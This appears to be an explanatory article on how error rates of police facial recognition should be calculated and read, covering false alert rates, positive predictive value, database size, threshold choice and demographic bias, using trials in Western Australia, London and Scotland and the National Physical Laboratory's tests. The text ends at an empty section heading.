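The Western Australian police divided their nine incorrect alerts by the 1,380,882 faces scanned and published an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". As a share of the 292 alerts, the same nine errors are 3.1 per cent, more than 4,700 times the published rate. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*.

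Both divisions are correct, but they have different uses. A shopper in Perth who isn't on the list and wants to know the risk of setting off an alert by walking past needs the rate per face, about 1 in 153,000. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, about 1 in 32, so it is a mistake to give them the rate per face.

The rate of false alerts per face scanned is almost the same as the FPIR, since nearly every face belongs to someone who isn't on the list. It doesn't measure how often the alerts are wrong. On 9 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police's cameras in Croydon scanned 7,720 faces and raised nine alerts, one of them false. The force recorded a "false alert rate" of 0.01 per cent for that day, although 11 per cent of the alerts were false. Even the Cardiff final would have had a low error rate by this method. If the cameras there had scanned 200,000 faces,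 the 2,297 false alerts would have been an error rate of 1.1 per cent, and the force could have claimed that the system was right about nearly 99 per cent of the public.

Percentages this small are also hard to check by eye. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded one false alert among 12,308 faces and gave the rate as 0.00008 per cent. The correct rate is 0.008 per cent, a hundred times as high. Evidently someone divided one by 12,308 and forgot to convert the result to a percentage. The same mistake would be easy to notice if the rate were one in twelve.

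The rate per alert, which is 100 per cent minus the PPV, doesn't show how many people the system wrongly flags. If a force scans ten times as many people of the same kind, it will wrongly flag ten times as many, but the rate per alert won't change. The rate also doesn't show what happened to those people. In London, four of the ten people wrongly flagged were never stopped, while in Western Australia all nine false alerts led to what the police commissioner called an "interaction".

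Its other weakness is that it depends on both the quality of the software and the make-up of the crowd. South East Londoner reports that the share of London's alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020, or seven in eight, to 0.56 per cent in 2025. Better software, a stricter threshold, a different watchlist or a move to places where more of the passers-by are wanted could each have contributed, and the percentage doesn't show how much each did. The rate of false alerts per face scanned would help, because it doesn't depend on how many wanted people walk past.

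Someone judging a system therefore needs to know how many faces it scanned, how many alerts it gave and how many of those alerts were wrong. Both rates can be calculated from these counts, but neither measures how many people the system missed.

### How a force gets a high PPV

Critics of live face recognition often use examples like this one from Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group. A system with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent scans 100,000 innocent people and one suspect. It raises 100 false alarms, so any given alert has a 99 per cent chance of being for an innocent person.

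The arithmetic is right and the example teaches base rates well, but it is badly inaccurate as a description of recent police use. In Western Australia, the cameras made about 20 correct matches for every 100,000 faces scanned, and the false positive rate was about 150 times lower than 0.1 per cent. At that rate, scanning 100,000 faces would usually produce no more than one false alert.

The critics' 0.1 per cent does, however, match police guidance. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most live deployments. The Home Office used the same figure as its target at Holyhead. With ten listed people in a crowd of 30,000 and a TPIR of 89 per cent, a system right at that limit would raise about 30 false alerts and nine correct ones, for a PPV of 23 per cent. A force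 could therefore meet the guidance even though about three in four of its alerts were wrong. London and Western Australia did well because their FPIRs were far below the limit.

The most direct way to reduce false positives is to set a high threshold. London's record lists a minimum setting of 0.64 for every deployment in 2026, and the Western Australian police describe theirs as "conservative". London's cameras produced about 207 right alerts for each wrong one, while the worked example produced fewer than two. Most of this difference was in the false positives, since London had a little over twice as many right alerts per face scanned as the example but only about one-fiftieth as many wrong ones. The threshold doesn't account for all of the difference, because the software was different too (NEC's in London, Corsight's in the example).

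The watchlist and the location also matter because they determine the base rate. A list of people who live nearby and have no reason to hide will produce more correct alerts than a list of fugitives who left the country. In Western Australia, 146 of the 283 correct alerts were for registered sex offenders. The police already supervise many of them, so they may well be easier to find in a shopping street than someone avoiding arrest. If the force had left them off the list and still had all nine false alerts, its PPV would have been 94 per cent instead of 97. Some of the false alerts might also have gone, because a stranger is less likely to resemble someone on a shorter list.

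Officers care about whether an alert is right, and a force that makes its alerts more likely to be right by choosing its watchlist and location sensibly has used the technology well. But the resulting PPV depends on the whole deployment, so a vendor can't promise it for the software alone.

### Why the PPV does not travel

Two trials in London had about the same rate of false alerts per face scanned but very different numbers of arrests. In Croydon, police put cameras on lampposts and similar street fixtures for a six-month pilot. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports one false alert. London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in their own trial and also had one false match, but *London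 expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that face recognition led directly to no arrests.

Both systems had an error rate of around 1 in 500,000 faces. If each arrest in Croydon followed a correct alert, the PPV there was at least 99.4 per cent. There were no arrests on the railway, but there may still have been correct alerts. With one false alert, a single correct alert would have given a PPV of 50 per cent, and nine would have given 90 per cent. A rail manager who expected 99 per cent of alerts to be right because of the Croydon results could have been badly wrong, even with software that performed just as well.

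The base rate can also shift within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the Western Australia Police Force scanned 223,749 faces and had 15 alerts, or one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 in the rest of the trial. The families at the show were evidently less likely to be on a police list than the people at the force's other sites. If false alerts came at the trial's average rate, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, and the PPV at the show would have been about 90 per cent. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* gives 33 alerts for the trial's first week, two of them incorrect, which is a PPV of 94 per cent. With so few errors, some of that difference may be luck.

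The same calculation works if the London cameras move to a new site. In 2024–25 they made one correct match for about every 1,450 faces and one wrong match for every 300,000. Suppose the force takes them to a concert where only one face in 100,000 leads to a correct match. If the false positive rate holds, there will be three correct alerts for each wrong one, and the PPV will be 75 per cent. If the lighting or the mix of people also makes false positives ten times as common, the PPV will be 23 per cent. The previous year's PPV of 99.5 per cent would still be accurate for the earlier sites, but it would not apply to the concert, even with the same product and threshold.

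The base rate is the hardest part of estimating the PPV at a new site, because nobody knows how many listed people will come. Past deployments at similar places help, since their number of correct alerts per face gives a minimum base rate, which leaves out the listed people the cameras missed. A user can also try several base rates to see whether the differences matter. At a threshold of 55 in the Corsight example, alerts are more likely right than wrong only if at least six of the 30,000 passers-by are on the list. An officer may not know the exact number but may have a fair idea whether six is plausible.

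### Police Scotland's searches

Less has been published about searches of stored images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) counted 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24, of which 81 (2 per cent) led to a match or an investigative lead. The share was 1.5 per cent for the Police National Database (57 of 3,813 searches) and 12 per cent for the national database of child abuse images (24 of 193).

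These figures are yields, which are neither PPVs nor base rates. A search can find nothing because the person isn't in the database, or because the software or the human reviewer misses them. The review found that some Scottish custody photographs have too low a resolution for the software to work well, so some of the 98 per cent of searches that found nothing were probably for people whose photographs were in the database.

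A yield is still useful because it can replace *b* × TPIR in the formula. Both are the share of all searches that end with the right person, provided the leads were correct and reviewers didn't discard many correct matches. Suppose Police Scotland had searched the Police National Database at a threshold of 0.80, and that the FPIR was 2.7 per cent, as in the laboratory's test. Every 1,000 searches would produce about 15 right matches and up to 27 wrong ones, a PPV of around 36 per cent. The PPV would be almost the same whether the yield was low because few of the people were in the database or because the software missed many of them. If as many as 15 per cent had been in the database, the PPV would be 39 per cent.

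The 2.7 per cent is the weak part of this estimate because it came from good photographs of volunteers, not crime-scene images. In practice, the operators also work from a list of possible matches and are told to ignore the similarity scores, so they use their own judgement to decide which candidates go forward. Police Scotland could replace this figure with its own by recording how often a candidate its operators accepted turned out to be the wrong person, but the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the force keeps no data on false positives.

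## How database size and the choice of threshold change the errors

The 2.7 per cent in the Police Scotland estimate also came from a test on only about 180,000 images, while the Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test. A real search therefore has roughly a hundred times as many chances of a false match.

### From one comparison to a whole database

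Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million. A comparison between the probe image and one stranger then has a 999,999 in a million chance of staying below the threshold. A non-mated search returns nobody only if every comparison stays below it. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself once for each of the *N* images in the database. In all other cases the search returns at least one wrong person, so

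$$\text{FPIR}(N) = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

When the result is small, it is almost equal to *N* × FMR. The table compares the two for an FMR of one in a million.

| Images in database | *N* × FMR | FPIR from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000% | 99.995% |

The average number of false matches per search is *N* × FMR, the number of images in the database multiplied by the false match rate. With a million images and an FMR of one in a million, the average is one, but some searches return two or three wrong people and 37 per cent return none.

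The National Physical Laboratory used this approximation to scale its Corsight results down to smaller watchlists. At a threshold of 45, it measured an FPIR of 1.2 per cent and from that calculated rates of 1 in 830 for a watchlist a tenth of the size and 1 in 8,300 for one a hundredth of the size. The full formula agrees with both figures to within 1 per cent, but this only checks the arithmetic, because the laboratory didn't run its video against the smaller watchlists.

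The College of Policing advises forces that the number of false alerts depends greatly on the number of people scanned and, "to a lesser extent", on the size of the watchlist. Under the laboratory's rule, however, doubling either one doubles the false alerts.

A larger database has little effect on TPIR at a fixed threshold, because the right person's score depends only on the two images being compared. TPIR falls when the user raises the threshold to keep false matches down. With 1,800 images and a threshold of 45, Corsight's estimated FPIR is 1 in 8,300 and its TPIR is 94 per cent. To keep the same FPIR with 18,000 images, a force would need a threshold between 55 and 60, where the TPIR is 87 to 89 per cent. With a watchlist ten times as long, the force would therefore miss another five to seven of every hundred listed people who walk past.

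### Lookalikes, relatives and repeated images

Comparisons between faces aren't fully independent. Kim and colleagues list identical twins, family resemblance and unrelated lookalikes among the reasons different people can be hard to tell apart.

Repeated images are the simplest case. The laboratory's 180,000 custody images showed only about 116,000 people. If a probe image resembles one photograph of a man, it probably resembles his other photographs too, so false matches tend to occur in the same searches. With an FMR of 1 in 6.6 million, the formula gives an FPIR of 2.7 per cent for 180,000 images. If every repeated photograph were an exact copy, the search would cover only 116,000 different faces, and the FPIR would be 1.7 per cent.

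Relatives violate the assumption in a different way. A man's brother is far more likely to match him than a stranger is. Adding a million strangers to the database doesn't add more of his brothers, but moving from a local database to a national one makes it more likely that a brother is in it.

Some people are also much more prone to false matches than others. In the Corsight test, the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from three volunteers, and the 21 at a threshold of 50 came from ten.

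Because of this unevenness, using a small test to predict the results of a large database can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the FPIR is 0.2 per cent because 2 per cent of people each have a 10 per cent chance of a false match and everyone else has none. With a hundred times as many images, nearly everyone in the vulnerable group would get a false match, but the FPIR would level off at 2 per cent. The formula would give 18 per cent.

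### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The Cognitec software had an FPIR of 0.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.85. A database of nineteen million images is about 106 times as large as the one used in the test. Extrapolating from the test result gives an FPIR of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁶, or roughly 19 per cent, so nearly one in five non-mated searches would return a wrong person. The next table gives the same extrapolation for the other thresholds.

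| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR measured at 180,000 images | FPIR extrapolated to 19 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0 to 8% |

The 19 per cent is based on about eight bad searches out of 3,914. Even if those eight were independent, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 9 to 35 per cent. The last row is a range because a test of this size could produce no false matches even if the true rate were as high as 1 in 1,300.

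Lookalikes and repeated images probably make these predictions too high, for the reasons above. Other differences between the laboratory's test and real use could make the true rates higher or lower. Unlike a real custody database, the laboratory's database had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of people from three ethnic groups. Its photographs were also much better than most CCTV stills.

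Good software can still find people among millions of images. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST test in which a leading system missed only 0.13 per cent of people in a database of 12.4 million. That test compared visa photographs with border photographs, and the miss rate doesn't show how many strangers the system wrongly matched.

### Lists without a threshold

Kim and colleagues distinguish closed retrieval, where the person is known to be in the database and the system only has to rank the candidates, from open search, where the system must also be able to reject every candidate. An investigator who turns the threshold off is doing closed retrieval, usually without knowing whether the person is in the database.

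A search with no threshold always returns a list of candidates. If the person in the probe image is not in the database (a non-mated search), everyone on that list is the wrong person, so the FPIR is 100 per cent for any database and any software. A threshold that is too low has the same effect. Even Idemia's algorithm, which made no errors at a threshold of 3500, had an FPIR of 100 per cent at 1000 in the National Physical Laboratory's test, because the highest-scoring wrong candidate always scored above 1000.

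The top candidate can't be right more often than the person being searched for is in the database. If that person is there in one search in ten, at least nine in ten top candidates are the wrong person, however good the software is. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates, though it notes that police lists may be shorter. A full list of 200 contains 200 wrong images when the person isn't in the database, and 199 when the search finds the person's only photograph on file.

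The list can still be useful, because a reviewer can reject every candidate on it. But a larger database makes that harder, since the closest match among 19 million strangers will usually look more like the probe than the closest among 180,000. If the extrapolation above is roughly right, the top-ranked stranger would usually score over 0.80.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

Since a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more misses, the right setting depends on how bad each error is. If *b* is the base rate, the average cost of errors per search is

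$$b\,(1-\text{TPIR})\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-b)\,\text{FPIR}\,C_{\text{false}}$$

where *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of missing someone and *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of a search that returns a wrong person. Nobody has to put either in pounds, because only their ratio affects the choice. The table uses the Cognitec results for 10,000 searches of 180,000 images, of which 1,000 are mated.

| Threshold raised | Extra people missed | False matches avoided | Avoided per extra miss |
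|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 3 | 1,755 | 585 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 5 | 936 | 187 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 16 | 225 | 14 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 55 | 18 | 0.3 |

A force that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false match should raise the threshold to 0.85 but no higher, because the step to 0.85 avoids 14 false matches for each extra miss. If it considers a miss 50 times as bad, it should stop at 0.80.

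A threshold that suits a small database can be too low for a large one, even if the police force weighs misses against false matches in the same way. With 19 million images, the extrapolated figures suggest that raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 would avoid 1,000 to 1,700 false matches, or about 18 to 31 for each extra miss. The force that considered a miss as bad as ten false matches should now choose 0.90.

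The harm from a false match depends on what happens next. If a reviewer rejects it, the reviewer loses a few minutes. If the reviewer accepts it, the police may investigate or arrest an innocent person. Patrick Grother, who advised a threshold near zero for a single important search, also said in Route Fifty that there can be so many searches, or so few people to check them, that the user "must insist on having a high threshold".

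Misses are easier to overlook. The laboratory's Idemia report considers how errors affect the people in the photographs, and finds that a miss generally has little impact on them. That is reasonable for a test of fairness between groups, but someone setting a threshold also has to consider the victim of an unsolved crime. Nasir Memon noted in Route Fifty that a very high threshold may also let a person avoid recognition by changing their appearance only slightly.

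### How British police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's work that the Police National Database software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing across the UK, ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of fewer investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. This account comes from NPCC documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

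The police chiefs accepted that the change had greatly reduced the bias, but they objected to its "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

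The fall to 14 per cent doesn't establish that the higher threshold made police miss suspects in serious cases, though if it did, "convenience" is a little unfair. A potential match is anyone who scores above the threshold, whether or not they are the right person, so a force can always get more potential matches by lowering the threshold. If the threshold were zero, every search the software can process would produce a potential match.

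### What the fall from 56 to 14 per cent shows

For every 1,000 searches, 560 produced a potential match before the change and 140 after it. These figures don't show how many of the 420 lost matches were correct.

The laboratory's results suggest that very few of the 420 lost matches were correct. In its test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8 per cent of the correct matches. If the NPCC's change lost no larger a share, the remaining 140 matches include at least 92 per cent of the correct ones. That would mean there were at most about 152 correct matches before the change, of which at most about a dozen were lost.

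However, the laboratory used good photographs. The right person can score much lower when the image is a blurred frame from CCTV, and a higher threshold would then remove many more correct matches. The table shows two hypothetical cases that both fit the published percentages.

| Per 1,000 searches | Right person returned, before | Only wrong people, before | Right person returned, after | Only wrong people, after | Right matches lost |
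|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images like the laboratory's | 140 | 420 | 130 | 10 | 10 |
| Much poorer images | 400 | 160 | 130 | 10 | 270 |

The police lost almost nothing of value in the top row, but in the bottom row they missed two-thirds of the suspects they had previously been finding.

Evidence from Scotland doesn't settle the question. Only 1.5 per cent of Police Scotland's searches of the same database led to a match or a lead. If forces elsewhere did as badly, only about 15 of the 560 potential matches were useful, which favours the top row. But Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low yield to poor images, and a higher threshold does most harm when images are poor.

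The police could test the higher threshold on their own records. They could take past searches in which other evidence later confirmed the person's identity, and count how many of those people score above the threshold. This count would leave out suspects whom the police never identified, but it would be far better evidence than the number of potential matches. The passages that Wilding and Boffey quote contain no such count.

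### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. According to the Home Office's summary, the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of mated searches in the test "at the operational setting used by police". At 0.85 the figure was 97.4 per cent, so the setting must be below 0.85 and is probably 0.80 or lower.

The extrapolation to 19 million images would then predict potential matches in at least 94 per cent of searches. The real share was 56 per cent before the change, assuming the police have since gone back to the same setting. It was 74 per cent of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to police inspectors' figures quoted in Candelario's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article for the software company CaraComp. The extrapolation therefore seems too high for the images police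 search with. Poor probe images may partly explain this, because they can lower strangers' scores as well as the right person's, and the software can't process some of them.

The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator accepts, and police must look for other evidence before acting. This is a good reason to tolerate a lower threshold if the checks work. In November 2026, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that some investigators didn't know the results were intelligence rather than evidence, and that some acted without making enough further enquiries. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account, adds that users had searched with blurred images and images containing several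 faces.

The NPCC documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Russell Webster, whose website covers drugs and crime, reports that retrospective face recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has since promised a new independent watchdog for police use of the technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

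### The replacement algorithm

Part of the problem was old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office chose to buy the Idemia algorithm instead. In December 2025 it planned to begin operational testing early in 2026, but the inspectors who reported that November still found the software in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

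Choosing a threshold is much easier with Idemia's algorithm, although its error-free result at a threshold of 3500 also came from only 180,000 images. At lower thresholds, its FPIR halved each time the threshold rose by 130 to 150 points. If that continued up to 3500 and the database formula held, the FPIR with 19 million images would be between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. This estimate is rough because it depends on two extrapolations.

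The police would also have room to raise the threshold further. At 6040, the algorithm still found 99 per cent of the people in the database, as many as Cognitec's did at 0.80. The test didn't include CCTV stills, so it is unknown how much of that room would remain with them.

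## Why error rates change with the people and the images

The National Physical Laboratory measured the Cognitec and Idemia error rates on clear photographs of 401 volunteers. Police search for other people, often with worse pictures, and either difference can change the error rates even if the software stays the same. A mismatch between the people and images in a test and those in real use is called a population shift.

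### Which figures survive a shift

A shift in the people or the images can change the base rate, the scores the software gives to pairs of images of different people, or the scores it gives to pairs of images of the same person. The table shows which test results remain usable after each change, as long as the threshold and database size stay the same.

| What changes | Example | TPIR | FPIR and FMR | PPV |
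|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Police move a camera from a high street to a concert with few wanted people | Usable | Usable | Wrong |
| Scores between different people | Young women replace middle-aged men in front of the camera | Usable | Wrong | Wrong |
| Scores between images of the same person | CCTV stills replace portraits | Wrong | Usable | Wrong |

The PPV fails in every row because it depends on all three. A threshold can also fail if strangers' scores rise. If a force chose 0.80 to keep its FPIR below some limit, that threshold no longer does so after the rise.

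In practice, several of these changes often happen together.

### The Cognitec results by group

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04 per cent for White volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers. The next table splits these groups by sex and adds the PPV that each pair of rates would give at a base rate of 10 per cent.

| Group | TPIR | FPIR | PPV at a 10% base rate |
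|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 99.2% | 3.0% | 79% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 5.3% | 68% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% | 53% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% | 96% |
| White women | 98.6% | 0.1% | 99% |
| White men | 98.8% | 0.0% | 100% |

The software found people in all six groups about equally well. The large differences are in how often it mistook them for someone else.

Suppose a force runs 10,000 searches for Black women and 10,000 for White women, and 1,000 of the women in each group are in the database. The software returns 994 right matches and 891 wrong ones for the Black women, and 986 right and nine wrong for the White women. So about 53 per cent of the matches for Black women are right, compared with 99 per cent for White women. The PPV of 80 per cent calculated from the overall rates at the same base rate is much too high for Black women and much too low for White women.

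These estimates come from few people. The test included 60 Black women, and their true FPIR could plausibly be from 5 to 15 per cent, which would put the PPV between 42 and 70 per cent. The White figure of 0.04 per cent appears to come from a single search that returned a false match. The FPIR for Black people may therefore not be exactly 138 times the White rate, but chance can't explain the gap. Even if the true White rate were 0.3 per cent, the PPV for White people would be about 97 per cent.

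An average for a broad group can also hide differences within it. The 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers is an average of 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. The FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

A higher threshold reduces these gaps but creates a gap in missed matches. At 0.90, the software returned no false matches for any group, but it missed the correct match in 17 per cent of mated searches for Black men and 1 per cent of those for Asian men. The National Physical Laboratory found that the differences in TPIR between the three ethnic groups at this setting were statistically significant. Scores for two images of the same person evidently also differ between groups, but at 0.80 nearly all of them were above the threshold, so the difference had little effect.

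### Changing the mix of people searched

An overall FPIR is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the searches:

$$\text{FPIR} = \sum_g w_g \cdot \text{FPIR}_g$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s share of the non-mated searches. If the three ethnic groups have equal shares, the result is (0.04 + 4.0 + 5.5) / 3, or 3.2 per cent.

In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 81.7 per cent of people were White, 9.3 per cent Asian and 4.0 per cent Black. Leaving out everyone else, the shares are 86.0, 9.8 and 4.2 per cent, and the sum becomes

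0.860 × 0.04 + 0.098 × 4.0 + 0.042 × 5.5 = 0.66 per cent.

The FPIR has fallen from 3.2 to 0.7 per cent because the average now includes more of the people the software seldom gets wrong, not because the software has improved for anybody. The 14 per cent of searches that are for Asian or Black people would still produce about 95 per cent of the false matches. The 0.7 per cent figure is about 16 times too high for a White person and about eight times too low for a Black person.

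The National Physical Laboratory made a similar calculation at a threshold of 0.70, using all six groups. With equal shares of each group, 34 per cent of non-mated searches returned someone. This fell to 15 per cent with census shares and 13 per cent with each group's share of police arrests.

The laboratory was mainly interested in whom the software wrongly returns. In a search with a CCTV still, a false match directly affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the still. With equal shares, 37 per cent of the wrong top candidates at 0.70 were Black women and 4 per cent were White men. With arrest shares, 9 per cent were Black women and 29 per cent were White men, because most of the searches were for White men. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

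That is true of the totals, but it doesn't make the algorithm's bias small. Black women account for 1 per cent of the arrests in these figures and White men for 69 per cent. Relative to their share of the searches, Black women appeared as wrong candidates about 20 times as often as White men.

### Why a balanced database matters

In this calculation, the laboratory changed only the mix of searches. It kept its balanced database, which held about 30,000 images of each of the six groups. A real police database is unbalanced, which affects each group's FPIR separately, because most false matches are between people of the same group.

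A database of 180,000 images with the same make-up as the arrest figures would hold about 1,800 images of Black women, instead of the 30,000 in the test. If all their false matches were with other Black women, their FPIR would fall from 9.9 to about 0.6 per cent, according to the formula for database size. White men would have over four times as many images as in the test, and so over four times as many chances of a false match.

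A larger database has the opposite effect. With 19 million images in the same proportions, about 190,000 would show Black women, over six times as many as in the test. The formula then gives them an FPIR of nearly 50 per cent at 0.80. Such extrapolations have proved too high for the images that police use, so there is little reason to trust this figure. But a group that makes up a small share of a national database can still have many more images there than in a balanced test.

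Amazon defended itself against the ACLU by pointing to the make-up of the database, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. If people of colour were over-represented among the ACLU's arrest photographs, members of Congress who were people of colour would have had more chances of a false match. This could explain some of the difference in false matches without any bias in the software. A police force searching arrest photographs would have the same imbalance, so people of colour would still face more false matches.

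### Why some strangers score closer together

Two strangers picked at random often differ in sex, age or ancestry, and any of these differences helps the software tell them apart. Strangers who have all three in common tend to get higher similarity scores. A false match rate measured on random pairs therefore understates how often the software falsely matches them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that collects the agency's current results, attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity and adds that they occur even in pristine images, so a better camera won't remove them.

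But every group contains people of the same sex, age and ancestry, so this alone doesn't explain why some groups have much higher error rates than others. One likely reason is that some groups appear less often in the training photographs. If these include few West African women, for example, the network gets little practice with the features that distinguish one from another, and the templates it produces for different women end up close together. NIST gives under-representation in the training images as a possible cause.

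*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that most algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but a number of algorithms developed in China had low ones. This is the best evidence that training affects error rates, though it is probably not the whole explanation. The Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which balanced training data still didn't produce equal performance.

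A small difference in scores can produce a large difference in false matches, because false matches come from the few pairs of strangers with exceptionally high scores. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, about one pair in 32,000 scores above it. The second column below shows how false matches increase if one group's scores are slightly higher. The third shows how misses increase if the average score for two images of the same person starts two standard deviations above the threshold and moves towards it.

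| Shift towards the threshold, in standard deviations | Pairs of strangers above the threshold | Same-person pairs below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1 in 740 | 15.9% |

A shift of half a standard deviation makes false matches about seven times as common but misses only three times as common. Real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, but the example helps explain why demographic gaps are usually much larger for false matches than for misses.

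Grother and colleagues found this pattern in 2019, when they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by factors below 3. In photographs from immigration benefit applications, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American police photographs, they were most common among American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

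The same study criticised how other researchers compared groups. Most real systems use one threshold for everybody, but many academic studies set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups had the same false positive rate, and then compared the misses. That method hides the difference in false positive rates, which is larger than the difference in misses.

### Whether newer algorithms have closed the gap

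Defenders of the technology reply that the best algorithms no longer have this problem. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the US technology think tank ITIF, pointed out that the 2019 study had found "undetectable" differences in false positives for some highly accurate search algorithms. This is correct, and Grother and colleagues called it an important exception. They noted that a search algorithm can use the other images in the database to reduce demographic differences, which a one-to-one comparison can't do.

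IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertises first place in most scenarios of NIST's latest search tests, including one with a database of 12 million people, and a "top tier" result for fairness in false positives. A top ranking counts in the company's favour, but it doesn't show how much false positive rates still differ between groups of people.

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Idemia's algorithm produced no false matches at a threshold of 3500, so no group had a higher false match rate than another. But the test included only about 590 non-mated searches for Black women. If their true false match rate were 1 in 200, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false matches in 590 independent searches.

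NIST's results for one-to-one algorithms are less encouraging. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of about one in 33,000, then measures the FMR for each group. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the most accurate algorithm in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, with FMRs of roughly one in 50 and one in 15,000. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the FMR was 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

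The figure of 358 is the least reliable of these, since it compares the worst of many small groups with the best. Some of the difference may also come from photographs filed under the wrong name, which can look like false matches and may be more common in some countries' records. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation that his company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. NIST's published tests carry more weight than a vendor's private figure, but that figure is a reason to measure the gap on the system in use.

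The federation also looked at how algorithms had changed over time. Some companies greatly reduced the gap within two or three years. Others became more accurate overall while the ratio between groups stayed the same or grew. Suppose the FPIR for two groups falls from 1 and 10 per cent to 0.01 and 0.2 per cent. The difference has shrunk from 9 percentage points to 0.19, but the ratio has doubled from 10 to 20. The rate has fallen sharply for both groups, and a vendor could accurately cite the smaller difference while a critic could accurately cite the larger ratio.

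A high ratio between two tiny error rates may not matter for unlocking a phone, but it can matter when searching a large database. Suppose the FMR is one in 100 million for one group and 23 times as high for another, and the database holds a million images of each group. If false matches occur only within a group, the FPIR is 1 per cent for the first group and about 21 per cent for the second. NIST warns that one-to-one differences grow this way in systems that search by making separate comparisons, but some search algorithms work differently and need their own tests.

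So the defenders are right about some search algorithms, but a product isn't necessarily one of them just because it is newer. A good new algorithm also doesn't help while a police force keeps using an old one, as British police did with Cognitec's.

### What poor images do to the scores

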